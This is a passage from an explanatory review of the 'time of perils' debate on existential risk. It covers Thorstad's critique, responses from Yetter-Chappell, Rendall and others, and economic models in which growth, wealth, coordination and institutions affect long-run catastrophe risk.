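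A much lower credence that risk will fall is enough if later centuries will be more valuable than this one. In Muñoz Morán's comparison, if value grows with the cube of time, a small, short-lived cut in risk is worth about 160,000 times as much with a time of perils as with constant risk. On those assumptions, a credence of about 1 in 160,000 in a time of perils would double the expected value of the cut.

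### What Thorstad says about small probabilities

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. He accuses Thorstad of treating the time of perils hypothesis as irrelevant because the case for it is inconclusive. This criticism is fair when someone infers a low expected value just from the hypothesis being probably false. If the hypothesis had a 40% chance of being true, it would probably be false, but the programme in the last table would still be worth at least 64v.

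Thorstad had already agreed in the 2022 discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils, with a very short perilous period and very low later risk, would give astronomical value on many assumptions. He gave four reasons why this doesn't settle the matter, and developed some of them in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 blog post in which he calls the critics' reply the "nontrivial probability gambit".

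Suppose that the best way of helping the distant future looks 10^15 times better than the best way of helping people now. A credence of 1 in 100,000 in the time of perils hypothesis lowers that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory behind the calculation, and about whether the future will be good, might each remove another factor of ten. Thorstad calls this "shedding zeroes" and thinks uncertainty about the time of perils alone might remove between three and ten zeroes.

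The multiplication is correct, but the size of each reduction is debatable. A 50% credence in a moral theory only halves the expected value. If good and bad futures would be equally extreme, doubt about which to expect reduces the expected value tenfold only when the odds are as close as 55 to 45.

The losses matter more to people who would ignore very small probabilities. Thorstad's 2025 post lists several proposed cut-offs, from 1 in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet) to 5 in 10^16 (the philosopher Bradley Monton). The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving great weight to the distant future, suggest that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If the time of perils hypothesis also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, the chance of both is 1 in 10 billion, which is below Condorcet's cut-off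 but far above Monton's.

**The risk might rise again.** A fall in risk is worth much less if dangerous periods keep recurring, even occasionally, though a single further one makes little difference in Muñoz Morán's model. Suppose the post-peril risk is 0.01% per century, except in every hundredth century, when it returns to 20%. The value of a safe future then drops from about 10,000v to about 480v, and the value of the programme from 160v to under 8v. Thorstad thinks this pattern is hard to rule out without relying on superintelligent AI, because more dangerous technologies and reckless leaders will follow today's.

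**The probability that risk will fall still needs an argument.** It is easy to invent hypotheses with enormous stakes. Thorstad imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols without end. He would give this a probability below 10^−100. Critics of Pascal's wager, which holds that a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, have long objected in a similar way that some other god might punish believers. In both cases, we can compare the hypotheses only by asking how plausible each is.

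Yetter-Chappell answers that he was making a point about expected value, not trying to prove the hypothesis. He offered 1% as an illustration for readers who already found a figure like that reasonable. He also thinks the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils, and he is surely right. The comparison with the time of carols shows that high stakes don't make a hypothesis credible, but it doesn't show that the time of perils is absurd.

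According to the hypothesis, existential risk has recently risen and is still growing, but will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there permanently. Thorstad observes that few quantities in nature behave this way. He says that before hearing any argument for such a fall, most people would give it a probability below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion.

### Is a permanently high risk any less surprising?

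Another participant in the 2022 discussion replied that the alternatives are surprising too, and compared four possible histories of existential risk.

- The evidence for high present risk is wrong, and the risk is low.
- The risk has always been high and will stay high.
- The risk was low, is now high, and will stay high until humanity dies out.
- The risk was low, is now high, and will become low again.

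Pessimists have already rejected the history in which risk is always low. The long human past rules out the one in which risk is always high, because the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries at a risk of 20% per century is roughly 1 in 10^194. In the two remaining histories, risk recently jumped from low to high, and it then either stays high or falls again. That jump is the most surprising event in both, so a pessimist has already accepted most of what is surprising about a time of perils. The participant saw no reason to think "high forever" much more likely than "high, then low", and wanted strong arguments before putting the probability of the latter below 10%, let alone below 1 in 100,000.

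Someone else objected that risk could follow more than two paths. If it rises and falls in long, regular waves, humanity may be near the start of a long dangerous phase. If it wanders at random, it is as likely to rise as to fall. If large changes are rare, it will most likely stay near its present level. All three patterns make lasting danger more likely. The objector added that the pessimist needs risk to fall both quickly and far, which is only one version of "high, then low".

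The first participant conceded that overlooking the waves was a fairly large mistake, and that such considerations might justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence that the risk won't fall in the required way. Even 99.9% confidence leaves a 0.1% chance that it will, which is far more than one in a million and just above the 0.06% needed to double the programme's value.

The same participant then looked for parallels in the dangers that individuals face. When someone's risk of dying jumps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5, as it might after a serious infection, usually either the person dies or the risk falls back towards its old level. The risk rarely stays that high for many periods in a row, but it also rarely falls far below where it started. The comparison therefore supports a return to something like the natural risk, which Ord estimates at about 0.01% a century, better than it supports Shulman's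 one in a million. It is weak evidence, because illnesses and technologies have little in common, and because most people whose risk stayed high have died and so are not counted.

Persistent risk and a lasting fall in risk must also hold for different lengths of time, which favours Thorstad. The persistent-risk view has its full effect if risk stays high for only about twenty centuries, because hardly any civilisation would survive longer than that. A lasting fall has to continue for thousands of centuries, so without knowing what would keep risk low, we should find it harder to believe.

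Both participants doubted that such reasoning could settle much. The objector thought it was a mistake to estimate how a technological danger will change without thinking carefully about technology. The other participant agreed that the situation is confusing, and took this as a reason to avoid extreme probabilities in either direction.

### Rendall's broader critique

Matthew Rendall makes a wider case against assuming a constant rate of extinction risk in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The essay defends longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. He begins with the *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which Rendall finds plausible if depressing, but less than a 1 in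 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years, which he finds much too low.

He offers several explanations. Some dangers are transition risks, and others may not exist, because superintelligent AI, for example, might turn out to be impossible. Whether it is possible is a fixed fact, so the risk doesn't arise independently each year. The *Stern Review* may also have chosen too high a rate, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it was at least ten times too high. If we find the two estimates equally credible, Weitzman's reasoning gives humanity about an 18% chance of surviving ten thousand years.

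Rendall adds that many catastrophes would leave survivors. A nuclear war could end civilisation without ending humanity, and the survivors might live on for a very long time. Other species would probably outlive even a disease that killed every human. Present policies on pollution, for instance, could therefore affect people or animals thousands of years from now even if the risk to civilisation stays high. This supports concern for the distant future, but not the claim that preventing existential catastrophe has astronomical value, because preventing catastrophes may save less if most of them are survivable.

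Rendall's most direct answer to Thorstad is that something might end the danger for good, such as a friendly AI with a permanent advantage over all its rivals, the settlement of space, or some development nobody has foreseen. He gives this a probability of 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said it was only his subjective judgement, though he felt fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

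What his figure means in practice depends on when the danger would end. Suppose we are 5% confident that risk will eventually fall to 0.01%. The programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8v if the perilous period lasts two centuries, but only about 1.4v if it lasts ten.

### Three conditions for a valuable fall

The pessimist needs a fall that is early, deep and lasting. Suppose we give each of these conditions a 50% chance, provided the ones before it hold. The chance of all three is then 12.5%, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 20v, if safety means a post-peril risk of 0.01% and it arrives after two centuries. At 10% for each condition, the chance of all three is 0.1% and the value is 0.26v. At 1% each, the chance is one in a million and the programme is worth barely more than if the risk were certain never to fall. (These figures slightly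 understate the value, because a later or shallower fall would also be worth something.)

The two sides mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to give each condition a probability of about 50% or about 1%. Rendall's 5% is an unexplained judgement, and Thorstad's one in a million is based on how rarely quantities behave in a certain way. Justifying one figure over the other would require a detailed account of how people would reduce the risk, and neither figure is based on one.

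## Whether richer societies will buy enough safety

Economists have proposed that growing wealth could lower existential risk even if people never become wiser or care more about the distant future. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while staying alive becomes worth more to them. A rich enough society should therefore spend a growing share of its income on safety, so the danger should peak and then decline. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, though he doesn't accept it.

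### From pollution to extinction

The idea comes from environmental economics. Countries usually pollute more as they industrialise. Some economists think this trend reverses above a certain income, because people who already live comfortably gain more from clean air than from another car. A graph of pollution against income would then look like an upside-down U, which economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. According to *High risk, low reward*, it is widely accepted that this process is too slow to prevent serious damage to the climate, but it may be enough to prevent the 10 to 20 degrees of warming that could threaten humanity's survival.

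Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft written at Columbia University, extended the idea to existential risk, and Aschenbrenner (2020) published it as a working paper with the same title. In his model, some people produce consumption goods and others produce safety goods, which range from pollution control to protective equipment for laboratories. Each sector employs workers to make the goods and scientists to invent better ways of making them. The risk of existential catastrophe at any moment is

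δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ̄ is a constant. If consumption rises by 1%, risk rises by about ε per cent. If safety output rises by 1%, risk falls by about β per cent.

Suppose ε is 1 and β is 0.5. If consumption and safety output both double, risk rises by 41%. To keep risk steady while consumption doubles, society has to quadruple its safety output. If instead ε is 0.5 and β is 1, doubling both outputs lowers risk by 29%.

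Aschenbrenner first assumes that the share of people working on safety stays constant. Risk then falls towards zero if ε is smaller than β, levels off if they are equal, and grows without limit if ε is larger. He describes the difference between ε and β as a measure of how fragile the world is.

### Why spending shifts towards safety

In a fragile world, survival depends on people moving into safety work. Whether they do depends mainly on γ, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

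When γ is above 1, the value of staying alive eventually rises faster than income. Suppose γ is 2 and someone consumes six times the minimum that makes life worth living. A year of life is then worth five times their yearly consumption. If their consumption grows tenfold, a year of life is worth 59 times the new amount, so they will give up a much larger share of it to avoid dying. They do this to protect their own lives, so the argument holds even if they care little about later generations.

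The economist Charles Jones built the model of life-saving spending that Aschenbrenner adapted. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much existential risk is worth accepting for the growth that AI could bring. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a rewrite of the 2020 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) compare his approach to Russian roulette, because each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk. They report that if γ is above 1 in such a model, it is best to stop developing the technology at some point.

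A single gamble shows why γ matters so much. Suppose AI will either kill everyone or permanently multiply everyone's consumption, and that a year of life is now worth five times a year's consumption, which is close to a recent estimate for the United States. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting. (These figures illustrate the principle and are not Jones's own.)

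| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 9% |
| 10 | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 17% |
| An unlimited amount | almost 100% | 17% |

If γ is 2, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even unlimited wealth wouldn't justify a risk of extinction above one in six. There is no such limit if γ is 1, and it could be rational to accept almost any risk for a large enough reward.

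*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) lists some signs that rich countries are already shifting towards safety. Health care takes up a growing share of spending and research, and the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But rising health spending is weak evidence that people will pay to prevent extinction, because people who buy medical treatment get most of the benefit themselves, whereas preventing extinction benefits everyone.

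### When catastrophe is avoidable

Even if risk falls forever, it may fall too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. If it halves every century, the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total, and humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it halves only each time the number of centuries doubles, from 10% in the first century to 5% in the second, 2.5% in the fourth and so on, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

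In Aschenbrenner's model, risk falls fast enough if safety is at least as powerful as consumption (ε is no larger than β) and γ is high enough. If ε equals β, for example, γ has to be above 1. The share of workers making consumption goods shrinks towards zero, but consumption per person keeps growing because technology improves.

If ε is moderately larger than β, risk can still rise and then fall, as pollution does in the Kuznets curve. If ε is much larger than β and safety research runs into diminishing returns too quickly, no division of labour between the two sectors can keep up with the danger, and catastrophe becomes certain.

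### Consumption or technology

Thorstad objects that consumption isn't what most pessimists fear. Burning more fuel does warm the climate, but the risks from AI and engineered diseases grow mainly with technical knowledge. He adds that we can't just replace consumption with technology in the equation. Technology is an input that helps produce both consumption and safety, so a result proved for consumption, which is an output, need not hold for technology.

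This objection has a partial answer. Knowing how to build a nuclear weapon doesn't hurt anyone until someone builds one, so what an economy produces may be a fair measure of some technological dangers. But it is a poor measure of the danger from a disease that a small group could make cheaply, because even a large cut in everyone else's consumption would barely affect that group.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model makes technology the source of danger. The level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. Society chooses the fraction x that it actually consumes and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The risk is

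δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

Here α is positive, so every advance makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. A single planner chooses x to maximise human welfare, giving less weight to later years.

While society is poor, the planner may spend nothing on safety, so risk rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner begins to give up consumption, and risk falls. If technology grows at rate g, the risk eventually shrinks each year by

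g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

When β is larger than α, humanity has a chance of avoiding human-made catastrophe forever if γ is above 1, and no chance if it is not.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows by 2% a year. The example starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It puts risk today at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, with a decline starting around 2050, and gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. They took γ and the growth rate from mainstream economics but chose α and β partly to produce a plausible present risk and a clear graph, so the 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

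Risk falls slowly in this example. By their formula, it eventually halves about every 170 years and takes about eighteen centuries to fall from its peak to 0.01% a century. Humanity can survive this because the risk starts shrinking soon and is much lower after a few centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model addresses Thorstad's point about consumption, but not his point that safety research can itself be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection, though they believe it withstands his criticism. They assume that β is larger than α, which means society can always lower risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains from technology on safety. That assumption is false if safety research creates too much danger of its own, or if some weapons have no defence. In their model, catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, an outcome they describe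 as destroying civilisation by other means.

### Whether faster growth would help

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology down while society learns to protect itself often does not reduce state risks, which last as long as a dangerous technology exists. Their main reason is that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. It also makes people richer sooner, and therefore willing to pay for safety sooner. In their example, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

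Stopping would be much worse, because a state risk that never falls eventually makes catastrophe certain. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, annual risk might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

If risk will never fall far enough, a catastrophe is certain at any rate of growth, but the rate can still affect when it happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that when γ is below 1, faster growth can greatly shorten humanity's expected lifespan. Someone who holds the persistent-risk view therefore has a reason to prefer slower growth.

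Faster progress raises cumulative transition risk if inventions are more dangerous when they arrive close together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by multiplying the risk by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ, where ζ is above 1. If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same danger whenever it arrives, so speed makes no difference to cumulative risk.

When society is already spending on safety and responds to the extra danger, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 if β is 2 and γ is 1.5. A brief speed-up could then lower cumulative risk even if ζ were well above 1. This result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. It doesn't apply to protective equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation overstates the importance of shared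 measures.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. Growth may still become too fast, according to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), an article about the paper on the business blog 2PM. If running more experiments at once raises risk more than proportionally, then beyond some speed the extra transition risk outweighs the benefit of spending less time in dangerous conditions.

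All these results describe a general acceleration in which every technology arrives sooner. Speeding up vaccines while slowing down the engineering of pathogens would probably do more good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule that faster technology can't change. Accelerating technology in this case can turn a real chance of survival into certain catastrophe.

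### Who pays for safety

The strongest objection to the economic argument is Thorstad's point that safety from extinction is a global public good. A country benefits from it whether or not it helps pay, so each government has a reason to leave the cost to others. Markets and governments also neglect benefits to future generations, according to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026).

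Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner faces neither problem in full. The planner may be impatient, but counts everyone's losses and can make everyone pay. We can see how much this matters by adapting their equations, replacing the planner with several identical countries that each set their own safety spending and count only their own losses. With twenty countries, each would pay for all of its own safety spending and receive a twentieth of the benefit.

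| Who decides | Approximate chance of survival |
|---|---|
| One planner for the world | 65% |
| Five countries, each for itself | 25% |
| Twenty countries, each for itself | 2% |

With twenty countries, risk would rise for about a century longer than under a single planner and peak about nine times higher, then fall at the same long-run rate. A world of separate countries could therefore follow a Kuznets curve and still be almost certain to destroy itself. These figures are rough, and real countries differ in size and sometimes cooperate, but they show that the optimistic result depends heavily on assuming a single planner.

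The calculation also leaves out military rivalry. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, pointed out that fear of being conquered can drive a country to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich it is. Wealth would then pay for more weapons as well as more protection. Another commenter welcomed the draft as a simple model but thought it should hardly change anyone's beliefs about existential risk.

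Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusions about growth, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's case that present policy is far from optimal. Shulman and Thornley argue that the benefits to the United States alone would justify the cost of preventing catastrophes. If they are right, governments spend too little even by the standard of national self-interest, so the public-good problem isn't the only reason they underspend.

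Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure probably leaves out a great deal, including the cost of safety rules and spending meant mainly to prevent smaller disasters.

### When science makes biology more dangerous

Matt Clancy, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asks whether funders would do more good than harm by speeding up science. Faster science would make people healthier and richer sooner, but terrorists may also learn sooner how to engineer deadly viruses. Clancy models this danger as a sudden jump in the annual risk of a biological catastrophe, and compares the expected harm with the historical benefits of science.

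In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no danger to civilisation itself, faster science is worth having as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people each year, or about 12 million at the present world population.

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the median specialist gave about 10%. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply about twenty times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters' do. But he argues that, for deaths short of a collapse of civilisation, both groups' forecasts are still well below the break-even level.

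The answer does change for extinction, because the specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk about 140 times higher. If the specialists are right, faster science does more harm than good in one version of Clancy's model whenever humanity's future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. By Thorstad's simplest calculation, the future is worth about four hundred years even if risk stays at 20% a century forever. A pessimist who trusts the specialists could therefore oppose faster science even without expecting a time of perils to end.

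If the superforecasters are right that the risk of extinction is tiny, the future would have to be enormously valuable for that risk to outweigh the benefits of faster science. Clancy leans towards their estimates and therefore towards faster science.

He also describes a case where delay would be useful. AI research, which happens mostly outside universities, might produce defences against engineered viruses at a pace that doesn't depend on academic biology. Faster academic biology would then bring the weapons sooner, but not the defences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude this kind of uneven acceleration from their main result.

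### Whether danger makes people impatient

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on people investing more in safety as danger and wealth grow. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that extinction risk weakens the incentive to do so, because people who may not survive have less reason to invest in the future.

Let m be the yearly chance that a given person dies of ordinary causes, and let M be the yearly chance of human extinction. Someone who cares only about themselves gives each year (1 − M)(1 − m) times as much weight as the year before. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves, in a family of constant size, uses a factor of 1 − M, because births offset ordinary deaths but not extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the danger grows.

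But this extra impatience is small at the pessimist's level of risk. A 20% risk per century is about 0.22% a year, so a benefit a century away keeps 80% of its weight. Growiec and Prettner report that economic models typically discount the future by about 5% a year for all reasons combined, which leaves a benefit a century away with less than 1% of its weight. Adding 0.22 percentage points to that rate makes little difference to most decisions.

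Greater danger can also make prevention more valuable, because there is more risk to remove. Suppose that people discount the future by 2% a year for reasons other than extinction risk, and that extinction risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year. The value of the future falls by about 30%, but a programme that removes a tenth of the risk removes ten times as much as before, so it becomes about seven times as valuable. The paradox applies to programmes that remove a fixed amount of risk, and to long-term investments unrelated to safety.

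Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a measure will lower the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner also takes the risk of extinction into account when valuing the future, and still spends enough to reduce that risk. So the extra impatience weakens the case for a fall in risk but doesn't overturn it.

A more serious problem, which Growiec and Prettner observe, is that governments mostly behave as if the risk of extinction were zero. How much safety people buy depends on the risk they perceive, so a rich society that doesn't believe in a danger won't pay to remove it, however highly its members value their lives.

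In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) accept that safety spending could produce a Kuznets curve unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it. For their own scenario of growing side effects, they use equations in which risk rises with consumption. In a fairly mild one, risk rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles. But risk never falls as consumption grows in that equation, so continued growth would eventually end in catastrophe.

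### Which assumptions carry the fall

If the world acted like a single planner, the size of the fall in risk would depend mainly on γ and on how far β exceeds α. The next table uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's long-run formula, with α at 1 and growth at 2% a year. It assumes risk is 20% this century, starts falling next century, and never drops below a natural risk of 0.01% a century. The last column gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, where v is the value of one century.

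| γ | β | Time for human-made risk to halve | Chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 years | 63% | 158v |
| 1.5 | 2 | 170 years | 51% | 127v |
| 1.1 | 2 | 730 years | 9% | 22v |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1,100 years | 2.5% | 6v |

The upper two rows are close to the 160v that Thorstad's formula gives for a sudden drop in risk after two centuries. A gradual fall can therefore support the pessimist's case about as well as a sudden one, as long as it starts soon and continues. But the table assumes the fall starts next century. A later start would lower every figure in the last two columns, so the table makes the pessimist's task look easier than it is.

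Economists have estimated γ from how people work, save and invest, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central figure. These estimates come from ordinary choices about money, so they may be a poor guide to what people will do when they are many times richer, but they support a value above 1.

The evidence about β is much weaker, because nobody knows how much existential risk an extra dollar of safety spending removes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much can depend on this for AI. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month while delaying progress by at most a year, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. No one has measured the starting figures, so Gan takes them from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

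In Gan's scenario, the most advanced AI would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all of a company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, and it also needs computing power to develop the AI and serve its customers. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises, however much the company was willing to spend.

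## Whether wisdom and institutions will catch up with technology

The economic argument assumes that people grow richer but otherwise stay as they are, whereas Sagan and Ord hope humanity will change how it makes decisions. Both attribute the danger to too little wisdom rather than too much technology. Sagan warned that if humans "accumulate only power and not wisdom", they will surely destroy themselves. He added that any humans still alive in the distant future will have changed their institutions and themselves, much as natural selection leaves only the creatures that could survive. That may be true of any survivors, but it gives no reason to expect that there will be any.

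### Existential security

Ord calls the goal "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. In his account, quoted at length in the EA Forum post *What is existential security*, people first have to get through the immediate dangers. They also have to build lasting safeguards, so that later generations manage each new danger from the start or avoid it altogether. Ord thinks people can do this without foreseeing every danger now.

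He wants risk to keep falling but doesn't ask for it to reach zero. Even a steady risk of 1% a century would leave humanity, on average, with only about 5% as much time as it has already survived. If risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The starting level matters a lot, since the same decline from 20% would leave only about a 12% chance.

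A continuing decline in risk also matters more for the astronomical value thesis than the first big drop. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.6v if risk falls from 20% to 1% after two centuries and stays there. If human-made risk instead keeps falling by a tenth every century after that drop, with natural risk fixed at 0.01%, the same cut is worth about 145v.

Ord gives two reasons why a decline in existential risk might continue. Some work, such as learning how catastrophes happen or founding institutions to prevent them, lowers risk for many centuries, so constant effort could keep reducing it. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. Both reasons concern a decline that has already started, so Ord needs another reason to think one will start soon.

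### Can a civilisation become wise?

Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power while still immature. He hopes humanity will develop what he calls civilisational virtues, including prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, fairness and unity. These are traits of humanity as a whole, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that a civilisation could have virtues such as prudence. He compares it to the scientific community, which slowly corrects the biases and mistakes of individual scientists through shared rules and routines. He doubts that humanity can yet act as a single agent, because no institution has enough control over what states do together. He also thinks that the reasons for good behaviour matter, so he wouldn't call a peaceful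 totalitarian state virtuous, or a world kept at peace by fear of nuclear retaliation.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks and abstract probabilities.

Thorstad replies in *High risk, low reward* that neither Sagan nor Ord explains much about what wisdom is, why it should increase dramatically, or how it would quickly lower the risk. He finds Bostrom's hope reasonable, but the trends behind it are familiar and moderate, and the pessimist needs risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The first criticism is slightly unfair to Ord, who names some of the institutions he has in mind but doesn't show that people will build them in time.

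Bostrom later estimated, in his paper on the vulnerable world, that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would lower the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether one person with such a weapon could kill a million people or everyone, so nobody knows how many willing attackers civilisation could survive. Halving their number helps only if that limit lies between the old number and the new one. By the same reasoning, reducing the number tenfold would lower the risk by roughly 17% to 33%.

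Better motives could do more to prevent wars, because only a few governments would have to change. Bostrom points out that technology rewarding a first strike would be much less alarming if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### Would unity lower the risk only twentyfold?

Thorstad tests Ord's idea by estimating what unity could achieve. A country that acts only for its own citizens ignores the harm a global catastrophe would do to everyone else. If the country has 5% of the world's people, a united humanity would count twenty times as much harm. Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, which is far less than the pessimist needs.

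He describes many nations as having at least 5% of the world's population, but only China and India do. Each has more than a sixth, so the factor for each is about six. The factor is about 24 for the United States, which has about 4%, and more than 100 for Britain, which has less than 1%. Twenty is still a fair round number for the most powerful countries.

Risk may not fall in proportion to the importance people give it. The first safety measures are usually the most effective, so giving the risk twenty times as much weight might reduce it by a factor of less than twenty. In the calculation adapted from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, peak risk was about nine times as high with twenty separate countries as with a single planner.

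But cooperation can also remove a danger completely. Suppose two rival countries can each build a new weapon. Building it gives a country an advantage worth 2 points and makes its rival 2 points worse off. Each weapon also creates a risk of disaster that makes both countries 1 point worse off. Whatever its rival does, a country gains 1 point by building (2 − 1), so both countries build, and each ends up 2 points worse off than if neither had.

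A government responsible for both countries would count each disaster as 2 points of harm instead of 1, so it would give the danger only twice as much weight. But because one country's advantage is the other's loss, it would also have nothing to gain from weapons. It would build none, and the danger would disappear. Thorstad's calculation includes the extra weight on safety but leaves out the loss of the motive for taking the risk.

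Ord describes a similar effect. In a passage quoted in a Daily Caller News Foundation commentary, he writes that multilateral action can replace "a reliance on countries' altruism with a reliance on their prudence".

The next table assumes that unity removes all the risk caused by rivalry between states and divides the remaining risk by 20. It also assumes that risk starts at 20% and that unity arrives after two centuries.

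| Share of risk caused by rivalry | Risk that remains per century | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.6v |
| 50% | 0.5% | 3.2v |
| 90% | 0.1% | 16v |
| 99% | 0.01% | 160v |

Unity could therefore reduce the risk much more than Thorstad allows. But it would bring the risk down to 0.01% only if rivalry caused 99% of the danger, which seems too high. Competition probably accounts for a good deal of the risk from AI, but a terrorist could release an engineered disease even without an arms race.

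### The value of patience

Some governments have set up citizens' assemblies to represent future generations or appointed commissioners to protect them. Thorstad accepts that such reforms have increased attention to climate change, but doubts that they could persuade impatient people to make great sacrifices for the far future. He expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are. Sandberg sees a similar conflict, because giving up quick improvements for safety may leave people now alive worse off. Voters do tolerate some institutions more patient than they are, such as independent central banks, but these require only small sacrifices, which bring benefits within years.

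The effect of patience also depends on what people expect later generations to do. If risk stays at 20% a century forever, someone who cares about every future century has only five times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe now as someone who cares about this century alone. If risk will instead fall to 0.01% after two centuries, they have about 8,000 times as much. Even a perfectly patient government would therefore have an overwhelming reason to act only if it expected its successors to keep the risk low. Such expectations could be partly self-fulfilling, whether they are of safety or of lasting danger.

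### Policing everyone and governing every state

Bostrom thinks that a world vulnerable to its own inventions would need to develop preventive policing so reliable that no individual or small group could carry out a gravely illegal act. It would also need global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital security is at stake. This is his main proposal, and it doesn't depend on people becoming better.

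Policing is meant to stop malicious people from using weapons that only a few people would need to operate, while governance is meant to prevent arms races, first strikes, and disasters such as extreme warming that build up from many small harms. Some dangers would require both. If a single release of an engineered disease could kill billions, one country without effective policing would endanger all the others, and someone would have to compel it to act.

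To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

Even this might not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them made one attempt with a weapon that could end civilisation, and the police had a 99.99% chance of stopping each attempt, there would still be a slightly better than even chance that at least one succeeded.

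Bostrom doesn't claim that the benefits of these measures outweigh their dangers. Surveillance could help a despotic government crush every rebellion, or help an intolerant majority punish unusual opinions. A world government controlled by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Better policing at home could make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. The economist Robin Hanson also warns against relying too heavily on governance. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he also doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

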